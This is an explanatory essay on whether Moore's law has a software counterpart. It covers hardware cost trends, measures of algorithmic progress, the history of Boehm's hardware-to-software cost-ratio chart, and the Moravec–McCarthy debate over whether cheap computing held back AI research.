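# Does Moore's law apply to software? Hardware costs, algorithmic progress and the pace of invention

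## What would it mean for Moore's law to apply to software?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches a chip uses to calculate. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who co-founded the chip makers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel. It is a trend in one industry rather than a law of physics, but it lasted so long that people now use the phrase loosely for the exponential fall in the cost of computing.

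Computers also need software, the programs that direct the machine, and these programs improve too. It is hard to tell whether software improves at a similar pace to hardware, partly because it is unclear what to measure.

### What Moore counted

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components makes each one cheaper because they share the cost of the same silicon and package. But a more crowded chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect, so fewer chips work, and past some point the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number with the lowest cost per component at 50 in 1965. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

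Moore drew his trend line through only five data points, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), an IEEE Spectrum article by Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing. His forecast that the number of components would keep doubling for a decade still held up well. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted.

The 1965 article also forecasts cost, which improves more slowly than the component count. Moore expected the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1970 to hold about 1,000 components, twenty times as many as in 1965, and each component to cost a tenth as much. The count would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and the number of components a dollar buys by about 1.6.

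Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the trend down into its causes. Sixteen annual doublings since 1959 came to a 65,000-fold increase. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as much into the same area, which together explained a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon on wiring and on the gaps between components. Cleverness had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines, but the newest memory designs had almost no wasted space left. Moore therefore expected only one more factor of four from it, and predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. Logic chips have kept to roughly that pace since the early 1970s, according to IEEE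 Spectrum.

Even the hardware trend depended as much on good ideas as on physical shrinking for its first sixteen years, and there was a limit to how much those ideas could contribute. Software may face a similar limit, because it consists almost entirely of ideas.

### From a count of transistors to the price of calculation

Nobody buys a computer for its transistor count. As Our World in Data points out, the count matters to users only through things like speed and cost. The link to cost needs an extra assumption, which the economist Kenneth Flamm makes explicit. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of a transistor as a product:

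*cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of working silicon × area per transistor*

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new generation of manufacturing equipment about every three years. Each generation cut the width of the smallest feature by 30 percent, which halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant because manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers, the discs from which they cut chips. The cost of a transistor therefore halved every three years, or fell by 21 percent a year. Once new generations came every two years, it fell by almost 30 percent a year. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon had risen as fast as transistors shrank, the number of transistors on a chip could have kept doubling without each one becoming cheaper.

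For several decades, shrinking transistors also made them faster and reduced their power use. This pattern, called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM, broke down in the early 2000s. Flamm finds that the decline in manufacturing cost has also slowed greatly, and dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014. He suggests that better software, rather than cheaper hardware, may become the main focus of innovation in computing over the next 50 years.

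The performance per dollar of specialized AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It weights each operation by the number of bits involved, so a switch to less precise arithmetic does not by itself count as progress.

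The estimate covers only twelve quarters, and its 90 percent range runs from 1.36 to 1.66. Growth was also uneven, at about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The performance figures are theoretical peaks from specification sheets, which real programs may not reach. Comparing two chips over a longer period gives the same rate as the estimate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37 times in nine years, or 1.49 times a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower pace across chip generations since the early 2010s, a doubling roughly every 2.5 years, or about 1.32 times a year. Only part of these gains comes from denser transistors. The rest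 comes from better chip designs and less precise arithmetic, and most of the easy gains from lower precision are probably gone.

### Growth rates and doubling times

To compare hardware with software one needs to convert between yearly growth and doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has grown by *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

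*doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g*

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the natural log of the yearly improvement factor. At the current hardware rate of 1.49, it is 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. A factor of 3 a year gives 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. A factor of 10 a year gives 0.693 / 2.303 = 0.30 years, or 3.6 months.

Researchers commonly assume a factor of 3 a year for AI software. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of around 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. Compounded over ten years, an annual factor of 1.49 multiplies a quantity by 54, a factor of 3 by 59,000, and a factor of 10 by ten billion.

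### Four kinds of software progress

All of this assumes we know what is growing. "Software progress" can mean that a program needs less compute for the same result, where compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It can also mean that a programmer gets more done in a day, that there is more code in the world, or that programs perform more functions that people find useful.

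Even specialists group different kinds of progress under one heading. Epoch AI's topic page *AI software progress* defines its subject as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, but it also lists a July 2026 finding about programmers' output. In a year, the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added very-high-effort code to it rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent. This is a striking change in programmers' output, but it doesn't show whether the resulting code runs more efficiently.

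A program can improve in one of these senses while getting worse in another, as an invented example shows. A shop has a list of 10,000 customers, some of them entered twice, and a program that finds the duplicates by comparing every name with every other name, which takes about 50 million comparisons. The shop's one programmer spends a year rewriting the program to sort the list alphabetically and then compare only neighbors, which takes about 143,000 comparisons. The new version is also 240 lines shorter. The following year the programmer adds twelve functions the staff asked for, using 20,000 lines of ready-made code. The program now reaches its data through a bulky general-purpose layer, and the search for duplicates takes five times as much computation as it did after the rewrite.

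| | Year of the rewrite | Year of the new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one duplicate search | 350 times less | 5 times more |
| New functions per programmer | 0 | 12 |
| Lines of code | 240 fewer | 20,000 more |
| Useful functions | no change | 12 more |

Measured by compute, the shop's software improved sharply and then got worse. By the other three measures, it didn't improve until the second year. The staff would probably agree with the other three, unless the program had become annoyingly slow. That complaint is behind Wirth's law, which says that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster.

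### Why software lacks a transistor

Transistors are a convenient unit because they are nearly interchangeable, and twice as many can carry out roughly twice as many steps. Lines of code are not interchangeable, since one line may do the work of a hundred others, and the best change to a program may be to delete some of it. The price of a copy is not a useful measure either, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing however good it is.

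Another difficulty is that the size of an improvement depends on the size of the job. Sorting the customer list first cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 6 for 100 names, 350 for 10,000 names and 24,000 for a million. Any single figure for the improvement therefore has to come with the length of the list.

Researchers who study AI face a similar problem, because different tests of ability use different units. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask how ten percent more accuracy on a mathematics test compares with a ten percent improvement in predicting the next word of a text. They convert both into training compute, the amount of calculation used to fit a model to its data. Training compute can serve as a common unit because more of it reliably makes models better.

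The **compute-equivalent gain** is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. To calculate it, Davidson and colleagues compare the performance of the old and new methods at the same amount of training compute. They then estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new one, and divide that by the original amount. If the old method would have needed five times as much, the gain is 5.

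In practice the third step often gives only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests must therefore be more than 20-fold, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

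The size of a gain also depends on the test. When OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. It would be absurd to call such a model "3,900 times better". The measure works best as a rough guide to how much a technique matters for a stated purpose.

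Like the saving from sorting, the gain can vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new method matches it with *C / f(C)*, so the gain at that scale is *f(C)*. A single number can describe the gain if *f* is constant. But if *f* rises with *C*, the measured gain grows as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new.

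Despite these faults, the compute-equivalent gain expresses software progress in the same terms as hardware progress, as a factor by which a dollar buys more. The two factors multiply as long as the gain does not depend on scale. If each year chips deliver 1.49 times as much calculation per dollar and new methods need a third as much calculation for the same result, then a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much capability as it did a year before, measured by the compute the old methods would need.

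### Three claims

People who speak of a Moore's law for software, or for progress in general, may have any of three claims in mind.

One is that software improves exponentially, so that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a similar factor year after year. This requires a regular supply of improvements. The shop's 350-fold saving was large, but the shop could make it only once. The trend should also show up on many different tasks, since a trend on one task may reflect only the effort that people happened to put into it.

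Another claim is that software lagged behind hardware because hardware took most of the money. When machines were very expensive and programmers comparatively cheap, the argument goes, budgets went into machines and few people worked on improving programs. Cheaper machines then freed money for software. Supporting this claim requires evidence that hardware did absorb most of the spending and that software improved faster once its share of the budget grew. The second is harder to show, because cheap hardware could have helped software without any change in budgets. The sorting method in the example is barely worth using on a list of 100 names, and a programmer whose computer could hold no more than that would have had little reason to look for it.

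The broadest claim is that invention as a whole follows an exponential trend. *Moore's Law, past and future* describes how "Moore's law" is used in this sense to mean accelerating change in all technology, and the best-known example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations of computing speed. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, observes that people have stretched the law from the cost of making chips to processor performance, economics and social development, often well beyond where Moore's assumptions hold. Choosing a unit is harder here than for software, because vaccines, bridges and chips have no common measure like compute. Chips are also a poor basis for generalizing, because they became famous for improving so much faster than other things.

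## Why did hardware once cost so much more than software?

Barry Boehm, who became a leading authority on software costs, took his first programming job in 1955 at the defense contractor General Dynamics. On his first day, his supervisor showed him the company's computer, which filled a large room. The supervisor told him that the company was paying $600 an hour for the computer and $2 an hour for him, and that he should act accordingly.

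The computer cost $600 an hour and Boehm earned $2 an hour as a programmer, so an hour of machine time cost as much as 300 hours of his work. An hour spent checking a program by hand therefore paid for itself if it saved more than 12 seconds of machine time. A mistake that wasted a ten-minute run cost $100, more than the $80 Boehm earned in a 40-hour week.

Boehm learned to read through his programs at his desk before running them, to have a colleague read them too, and to carry out each instruction on paper as the machine would. He also learned to make programs run microseconds faster. If a program repeated a step a hundred million times, making that step one microsecond faster saved 100 seconds, or nearly $17, slightly more than a day's pay. Boehm later admitted that he kept this habit even as machine time was becoming cheap.

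Saving money on hardware could also raise programming costs, which offset some of the savings. In figures Boehm later published from 34 projects at the aerospace company North American Rockwell, the cost of writing each instruction rose as a program approached the limits of the machine's speed and memory. Buyers typically left only about 15 percent of capacity spare, so programmers worked near those limits from the start.

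However, hourly rates alone are not enough to work out how organizations divided their money between hardware and software. Many programmers shared one machine, and it spent much of its time running finished programs. At Boehm's rates, programming would have made up 15 percent of the total cost if the company paid for about 53 hours of programming for every hour the computer ran. The actual split would have to come from organizations' accounts, which are surprisingly hard to find.

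### Boehm's chart

In May 1973 Boehm, by then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, published a chart of how computer system costs divide between hardware and software. Software's share starts at about 15 percent in 1955, climbs steeply through the 1960s and reaches about 90 percent in 1985. The chart became accepted wisdom almost at once. Spinellis's *10 Productivity Aphorisms* still presents a version of it as historical fact, with a software-to-hardware ratio of 15/85 in 1955 and 85/15 in 1985.

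But 1985 was twelve years away when Boehm published the chart, so its right-hand end was a forecast. Derek Jones, who studies data on software development, looked for the origins of the rest in The Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023), a post on his blog. He found the same chart in an Air Force study of the computing it would need for command and control in the 1980s, which Boehm had worked on. He also found three examples of actual or planned spending in a report that Boehm wrote for RAND in 1972:

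| | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, early 1970s | one part | three parts | 75% |
| A military command and control system | $50–100 million | $722 million | 88–94% |
| NASA | $100 million | $200 million | 67% |

All three date from the early 1970s, so they can't support the 1955 end of the curve. Jones thinks that end may come from Werner Frank's 1968 article *Software for Terminal-Oriented Systems*, which contains a similar chart running from 1952 to 1976. Frank, a co-founder of the software company Informatics, argued that the unit cost of hardware had kept falling while software costs had stayed the same or risen, so software made up a growing share of the total. He introduced the chart as predictions "based on present technologies", so it is weak evidence of actual spending in 1955.

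Jones also fitted a formula to Boehm's curve:

*software's share in percent = 6.2 + 85.3 / (1 + e^((1965 − year)/4.8))*

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It puts software's share of spending at 16 percent in 1955, 49 percent in 1965 and 90 percent in 1985. Its figure for 1972 is 75 percent, which matches the Air Force's estimate that it was spending three times as much on software as on hardware. Jones calls the fit almost perfect. Real budgets vary from year to year, so a fit that good probably means that someone drew a smooth line through very few points, possibly including the Air Force estimate.

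The chart also covers a narrower field than most people who reproduce it seem to realize. Its costs are those of command and control systems built to order for the Air Force, as Jones pointed out in *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (The Shape of Code, 2019). A bank that rented a standard machine for payroll was in a very different position.

There is some independent evidence that software costs had caught up with hardware costs by the late 1960s. George Armerding, also at RAND, wrote in *Computer Software* (1968) that the cost of developing and maintaining software was approaching that of hardware and had perhaps passed it. This was five years before Boehm's chart, which shows the two costs as equal in 1965, so the two men roughly agree about when software caught up.

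For the years before that, hardware's share is probably too high in any set of accounts, because computer manufacturers included programs in the price of the machines they sold or rented. Armerding noted in 1968 that software houses were selling management information systems in competition with ones that manufacturers supplied at no extra charge, and that one manufacturer had begun to charge separately for its compiler, the program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A change like that raises software's share of the customer's budget even if nobody does any more programming.

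### Why software's share would follow an S-curve

Even if the data behind the chart are thin, a simple model predicts a curve of this shape. In *Trends in Hardware and Software Costs as an Example of Structural Economics*, Vienneau (2013) assumes that every computer system needs hardware and software in a fixed proportion, say one unit of each, and that the unit cost of hardware falls faster than that of software.

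Let *h* be the cost of a unit of hardware and *s* the cost of a unit of software. Vienneau measures both in hours of labor. Software's share of the total is then

*p = s / (s + h)*

and the ratio of software spending to hardware spending, *p / (1 − p)*, is simply *s / h*. Suppose *h* falls at a rate of *a* per year and *s* falls at a slower rate *b*. The ratio *s / h* then grows at the rate Δ = *a − b*, which means that after *t* years

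*p / (1 − p) = (s₀ / h₀) × e^(Δt)*

where *s₀* and *h₀* are the costs at the start. Solving for *p* gives

*p = 1 / (1 + c × e^(−Δt)), with c = h₀ / s₀*

This is the logistic curve, whose slope at any moment is Δ × *p* × (1 − *p*). When software is a tiny part of the cost, a change in relative prices hardly affects the split, so the curve is nearly flat. It is steepest when the two costs are equal, and it flattens again when hardware is such a small share of the cost that making it cheaper saves almost nothing.

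In the model, software ends up taking nearly all the money as long as hardware makers improve faster than programmers. This happens even if programmers become more productive every year and software gets no more expensive. Economists know the same effect from live music. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so a concert has become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

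Vienneau illustrates the model by supposing that software was 20 percent of the cost in 1960 and 80 percent in 1995. The ratio of software to hardware spending then rises from 1/4 to 4, a 16-fold increase in 35 years, so Δ is ln 16 / 35, or 7.9 percent a year. Vienneau finds that the resulting curve looks very much like Boehm's. The shapes are similar, but Boehm's curve rises about twice as fast. On Jones's fit, it passes 20 percent in 1957 and 80 percent in 1974, which would need a Δ of more than 16 percent a year.

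Actual hardware prices create a larger problem. As the previous section explained, Flamm estimates that the cost of a transistor fell about 21 percent a year from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. If all hardware had fallen in price that fast from 1955 on, while the cost of programming stayed the same, the ratio of software to hardware spending would have grown almost 1,200-fold in 30 years. Software's share of the total would have risen from 15 percent to 99.5 percent by 1985. Nobody forecast a share that high. One reason is that a computer also contains cabinets, power supplies and printers, which don't improve like transistors. Another is that people responded to cheaper hardware by buying much more of it.

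### Why programming did not get cheaper as fast

The model assumes that programming improved more slowly than hardware manufacturing. The profession's history makes this plausible, at least for the price of a programmer's time. According to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*, speakers at a 1954 conference on training computer staff pointed out that the country had only 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates in 1951. There were already 2,000 to 4,000 jobs in computing, and most people then thought that programmers had to know mathematics.

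Employers had to train their own programmers. The System Development Corporation, which RAND had set up to write the software for the SAGE air defense system, trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts between 1956 and 1961, and then had trouble keeping them. By 1967 there were about 100,000 programmers in the United States, and an industry study estimated that employers needed at least 50,000 more immediately. *Fortune* reported that competition had probably made programming the country's best-paid technical occupation. Some New York firms sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

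Ensmenger and Aspray add that employers were mainly short of *good* programmers. An early study suggested that exceptional programmers were ten times as efficient as their average colleagues, and although the exact figure is doubtful, managers believed it. No aptitude test could reliably identify these people. A company that hired one had no obvious way to make its other programmers equally good, whereas a chip maker could use a better process in every factory.

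### When buyers can change the mix

Fixed proportions are a reasonable assumption for a missile-guidance computer that runs one program. In most other settings, people can save on programming by using more hardware, and this is worth doing more often as hardware gets cheaper.

High-level programming languages, for example, let a programmer write a program much faster than in the machine's own instructions, but the translated program often runs more slowly. Suppose the language saves 100 hours of programming and adds 10 seconds to every run. At Boehm's 1955 rates, the saving is worth $200 and each run costs an extra $1.67, so the extra machine time cancels the saving after 120 runs. If machine time falls to $6 an hour and the programmer still earns $2 an hour, that takes 12,000 runs. A company that then switches to the high-level language spends less on programming and more on machine time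 than if it had kept writing in machine instructions.

Economists measure how readily buyers make such exchanges with the *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ. When programming becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to hardware, buyers use about σ percent more hardware for each unit of programming. If σ is constant, then

*software spending / hardware spending = k × (s / h)^(1 − σ)*

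where *k* is a constant. Vienneau's model is the case where σ is zero. The next table starts from equal spending on both and shows what happens after hardware becomes ten times cheaper relative to programming.

| σ | Hardware used per unit of programming | Software's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 76% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 50% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 24% |

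The same fall in prices can therefore raise software's share of the budget, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the last row, hardware becomes ten times cheaper but takes a larger share because people find so many new uses for it. So we can't infer how fast hardware or software improved from their shares of a budget unless we also know how buyers reacted to the change in prices.

### One program on many machines

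Harvey Cragon's 1982 article *The Myth of the Hardware/Software Cost Ratio* compared the forecast with what had happened. According to The Shape of Code, Cragon cited several large markets in which the recent split between hardware and software costs was about the same as the one Boehm had given for the early 1970s, even though hardware had since become far cheaper.

Cragon argued that Boehm's figures described projects in which an organization pays to develop new software for a single installation, or for the first of several. Most software isn't developed this way. Once a program exists, another copy costs almost nothing, while each additional computer costs about as much to make as the one before.

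Suppose a program costs $900,000 to write and runs on a machine that costs $100,000. If *n* customers each buy a machine and share the cost of the program equally, software's share of their total spending is

*900,000 / (900,000 + 100,000 × n)*

With one customer, software accounts for 90 percent of spending on hardware and software, as in Boehm's forecast for 1985. Its share falls to 47 percent with ten customers and 8 percent with a hundred, although the program, the machine and everyone's productivity stay the same. In practice each customer would also pay for support and corrections, which keeps the share from falling to zero.

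Customers were already sharing costs in this way when Frank drew his chart. Armerding opens with a corporate treasurer signing a $30,000 check to lease a program for five years. Frank estimated that programming cost about $10 per instruction, so $30,000 would have paid for a custom program of only 3,000 instructions. A supplier could spend $300,000 on a program and recover the money from ten such customers.

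Frank's article predicted a serious shortage of software by assuming that users would not share programs. He supposed that 40,000 computers would soon have five terminals each, and that each of these 200,000 terminals would need its own program of 1,000 instructions. At $10 an instruction, the programs would cost $2 billion and take 100,000 years of work, which would have occupied nearly every trained programmer in the country. If each program had served a hundred terminals, they would have cost $20 million. Frank knew this and recommended general-purpose software that many users could share. As such software spread, his forecast of the cost ratio became less and less likely to come true.

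In a 1983 article called *The History of Myth No. 1*, Frank reproduced 15 charts from trade articles that treated Boehm's prediction as a measurement. He felt that he and Boehm were jointly responsible for the myth.

The Shape of Code also reports that Boehm replied to Cragon, correcting what he saw as misreadings of his argument and claiming that they agreed on the main points. That is plausible, since Boehm was mostly writing about large systems that the military ordered for itself, and Cragon didn't dispute that software could take most of the budget for those systems. Boehm had also used the ratio mainly to persuade people to look for cheaper ways of developing software. But he had suggested in 1973 that the Air Force trend was probably typical of other organizations too, and Cragon's evidence counts against that.

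Jones revised Boehm's forecast by fitting curves to further Department of Defense figures from a 1984 report. The curves put software at 84 percent of the department's computing budget by 1990, whereas Boehm had predicted a larger share by 1985. Jones asked readers for later figures, and without them nobody can tell whether the revised forecast was any more accurate.

### What expensive hardware did to software

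We can fairly safely conclude that hardware took most of the money in the 1950s, and that by about 1970 software cost more than hardware in large custom-built systems. For software that many customers shared, hardware may have stayed the larger expense for much longer. This partly supports the first half of the argument that software lagged because hardware used up the budget.

The second half doesn't necessarily follow, because a share of the budget is different from an amount of money. If an organization triples its spending on computing while software's share drops from 50 to 30 percent, it spends 80 percent more on software than before. And when customers share a program, a small part of each customer's budget can add up to a very large development effort. In the example with a hundred customers, the 8 percent still pays for $900,000 of programming.

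High machine costs also made it more rewarding to find ways of getting the same result with less computation, which is one kind of software progress. Boehm's computer cost $600 an hour, so if he had halved the running time of a job that took an hour a day, he would have saved his employer $300 a day, as much as it paid him for 150 hours of work. At today's prices, few programmers could justify their time that way on a single machine.

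The same price made it expensive to test ideas. A single ten-minute run cost as much as 50 hours of Boehm's time, so it made sense to try only methods he already had good reason to trust. This did little harm in work like payroll, where a careful programmer could check the logic on paper. It was a much greater handicap in fields like AI research, where people often had to run a program to learn whether it would do anything useful.

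## Did expensive computers hold back AI software?

There are three ways in which expensive or fast-changing hardware could have held back software, and they predict different histories.

The familiar budget argument is that machines used up money that could have paid programmers. If so, cheaper machines should have sped up software development even if they were no more powerful.

The weak-machine argument is that programmers couldn't try out their ideas because their computers were too slow or too scarce. If so, cheaper machines would make little difference until each programmer had more computing power, and fields with unusually powerful machines should have pulled ahead of the others.

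The waiting argument is that nobody needed to make programs efficient, because hardware improved so quickly that a slow program would soon run fast enough on a new machine. If so, programmers would have neglected efficiency most where their machines were improving fastest.

Waiting can certainly beat working. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-serious paper from 1999, considered a calculation that would take *N* months on a current computer. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, someone who waits *s* months before buying a computer gets the answer after

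*s + N × 2^(−s/18) months*

Waiting saves time only if *N* is more than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A ten-year calculation finishes soonest if its owner waits 40 months and then runs it for 26, a total of five and a half years. A programmer who can double a program's speed in less than 18 months improves it faster than the hardware does. But gains from programming and hardware multiply, so waiting can replace programming only for someone who needs a fixed amount of speed.

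### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI research is a useful test because Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded the power of its computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that the field had stalled for thirty of its first fifty years. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS.

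The table gives his figures for typical machines. The 1970s price comes from *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of a chapter of his book *Robot*.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | as much as a supercomputer in 1998 | a good part of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good part of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
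| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec attributed the falling prices to changes in AI's funding. In the 1950s people expected so much of AI, including automatic translation from Russian, that its few research centers had the largest computers of the day. The first programs were disappointing, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 the US government kept paying for medium-sized machines in case AI suddenly succeeded. Military funding dropped sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and researchers made do with aging equipment. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine in the late 1970s only because the manufacturer donated it. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then many more groups were sharing it. Improvements in hardware therefore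 went entirely into making machines cheaper and more numerous rather than faster.

By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost so little that there was no point in buying anything cheaper. From then on the computing power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, Moravec's caption to a later version of his chart, extends the trend to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

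He thought AI revived as a result. In the 1980s mobile robots couldn't reliably cross a room, and in the 1990s they drove across the country. The way programs worked also changed. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand to make efficient use of every instruction. When common computers reached about 10 MIPS, the first good programs for reading printed text appeared, and they also used mostly handmade rules for recognizing parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

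The flat line at 1 MIPS doesn't show one improvement, though. Many people used a PDP-10 at once, and Moravec (1976) estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that each got about a tenth of its power. A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to their own Sun-3 therefore gained roughly a factor of ten in computing power, several years before the supposed thaw.

Researchers also used weak machines partly by choice. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, pointed out that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the standard PDP-10. He suspected that his colleagues avoided the subject because admitting that AI needed far more power might make it look impractical and cost them funding. Meanwhile, they looked for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. Moravec compared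 this to designing the perfect airplane from first principles before anyone had flown a bad one. He argued that with more power, researchers could run competing methods against each other and learn from the results.

### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed with him. McCarthy thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

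Researchers argued about this in 1976, when Moravec claimed that computers were about a million times too slow for AI. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as sharpening contrast, to a million-pixel image. Moravec estimated that human vision does the equivalent of 10,000 such operations every second, making it 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10.

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, replied that then-current ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process a single image as thoroughly as a person does. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if only speed was missing, he should have been able to show a program that understood one picture.

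This is a strong argument that speed was not the only thing missing, since a slow computer with enough memory can eventually run any program that a fast one can. But slow computers could still have slowed research, because researchers have to find the right program first. Testing 1,000 versions at 44 hours each would have kept a PDP-10 busy for five years. McCarthy seems to have seen this, because he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

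He held to his main point for the rest of his life. McCarthy (2004) argued that there was no Moore's law for AI. He didn't think that another factor of 1,000 in speed, or bigger neural networks, would produce human-level AI without new ideas. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match people at a task, its programmers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He would therefore have taken success with a huge machine as a sign of its programmers' ignorance rather than as evidence against his view.

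McCarthy asked how little computing power intelligence requires, while Moravec asked how much would help people discover how to build it soonest. Both could be right, but only Moravec's question bears on whether hardware delayed AI software.

### Chess, the field with big machines

Chess programs got far more computing power than most AI programs because a winning one was worth millions of dollars in advertising. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs, and some lent their best machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, compared with a few hundred for most AI programs at the time.

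Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700 by 1997. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, large collections of known openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

Later data seem to support his view. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, enough for the stronger program to score about 80 percent against the weaker one. Deep Blue's designers had expected a similar gain of 200 points when they planned their machine. Across the records, differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. But programs and computers both improved steadily over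 those years, so a comparison with computing power alone attributes to hardware any gains from better ideas that arrived at the same pace.

Chess also had a method that let programs play better on faster computers. A program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. A machine 100 times as fast can search two turns further without anyone having a new idea. Nobody had such a method for understanding photographs or text, so a supercomputer might have helped those fields much less.

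Moravec noted that the prestige of chess attracted talented programmers and hardware designers as well as powerful machines. We therefore can't tell how much of the progress came from the machines alone. He named two other fields that could afford the largest computers, oil exploration and intelligence gathering, but both kept their results secret. Chess is good evidence that powerful machines help once a suitable method exists, but it gives us little reason to think the rest of AI would have advanced as quickly with the same machines.

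McCarthy (1997) thought faster computers had done chess research some harm. *AI as Sport* describes techniques that programmers dropped as computers improved. Early programs considered only the more promising moves, as people do. Around 1969 programmers began letting the computer examine every move, which worked better because the early programs sometimes threw out good moves. McCarthy compared the results to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of the field, likewise concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental insights.

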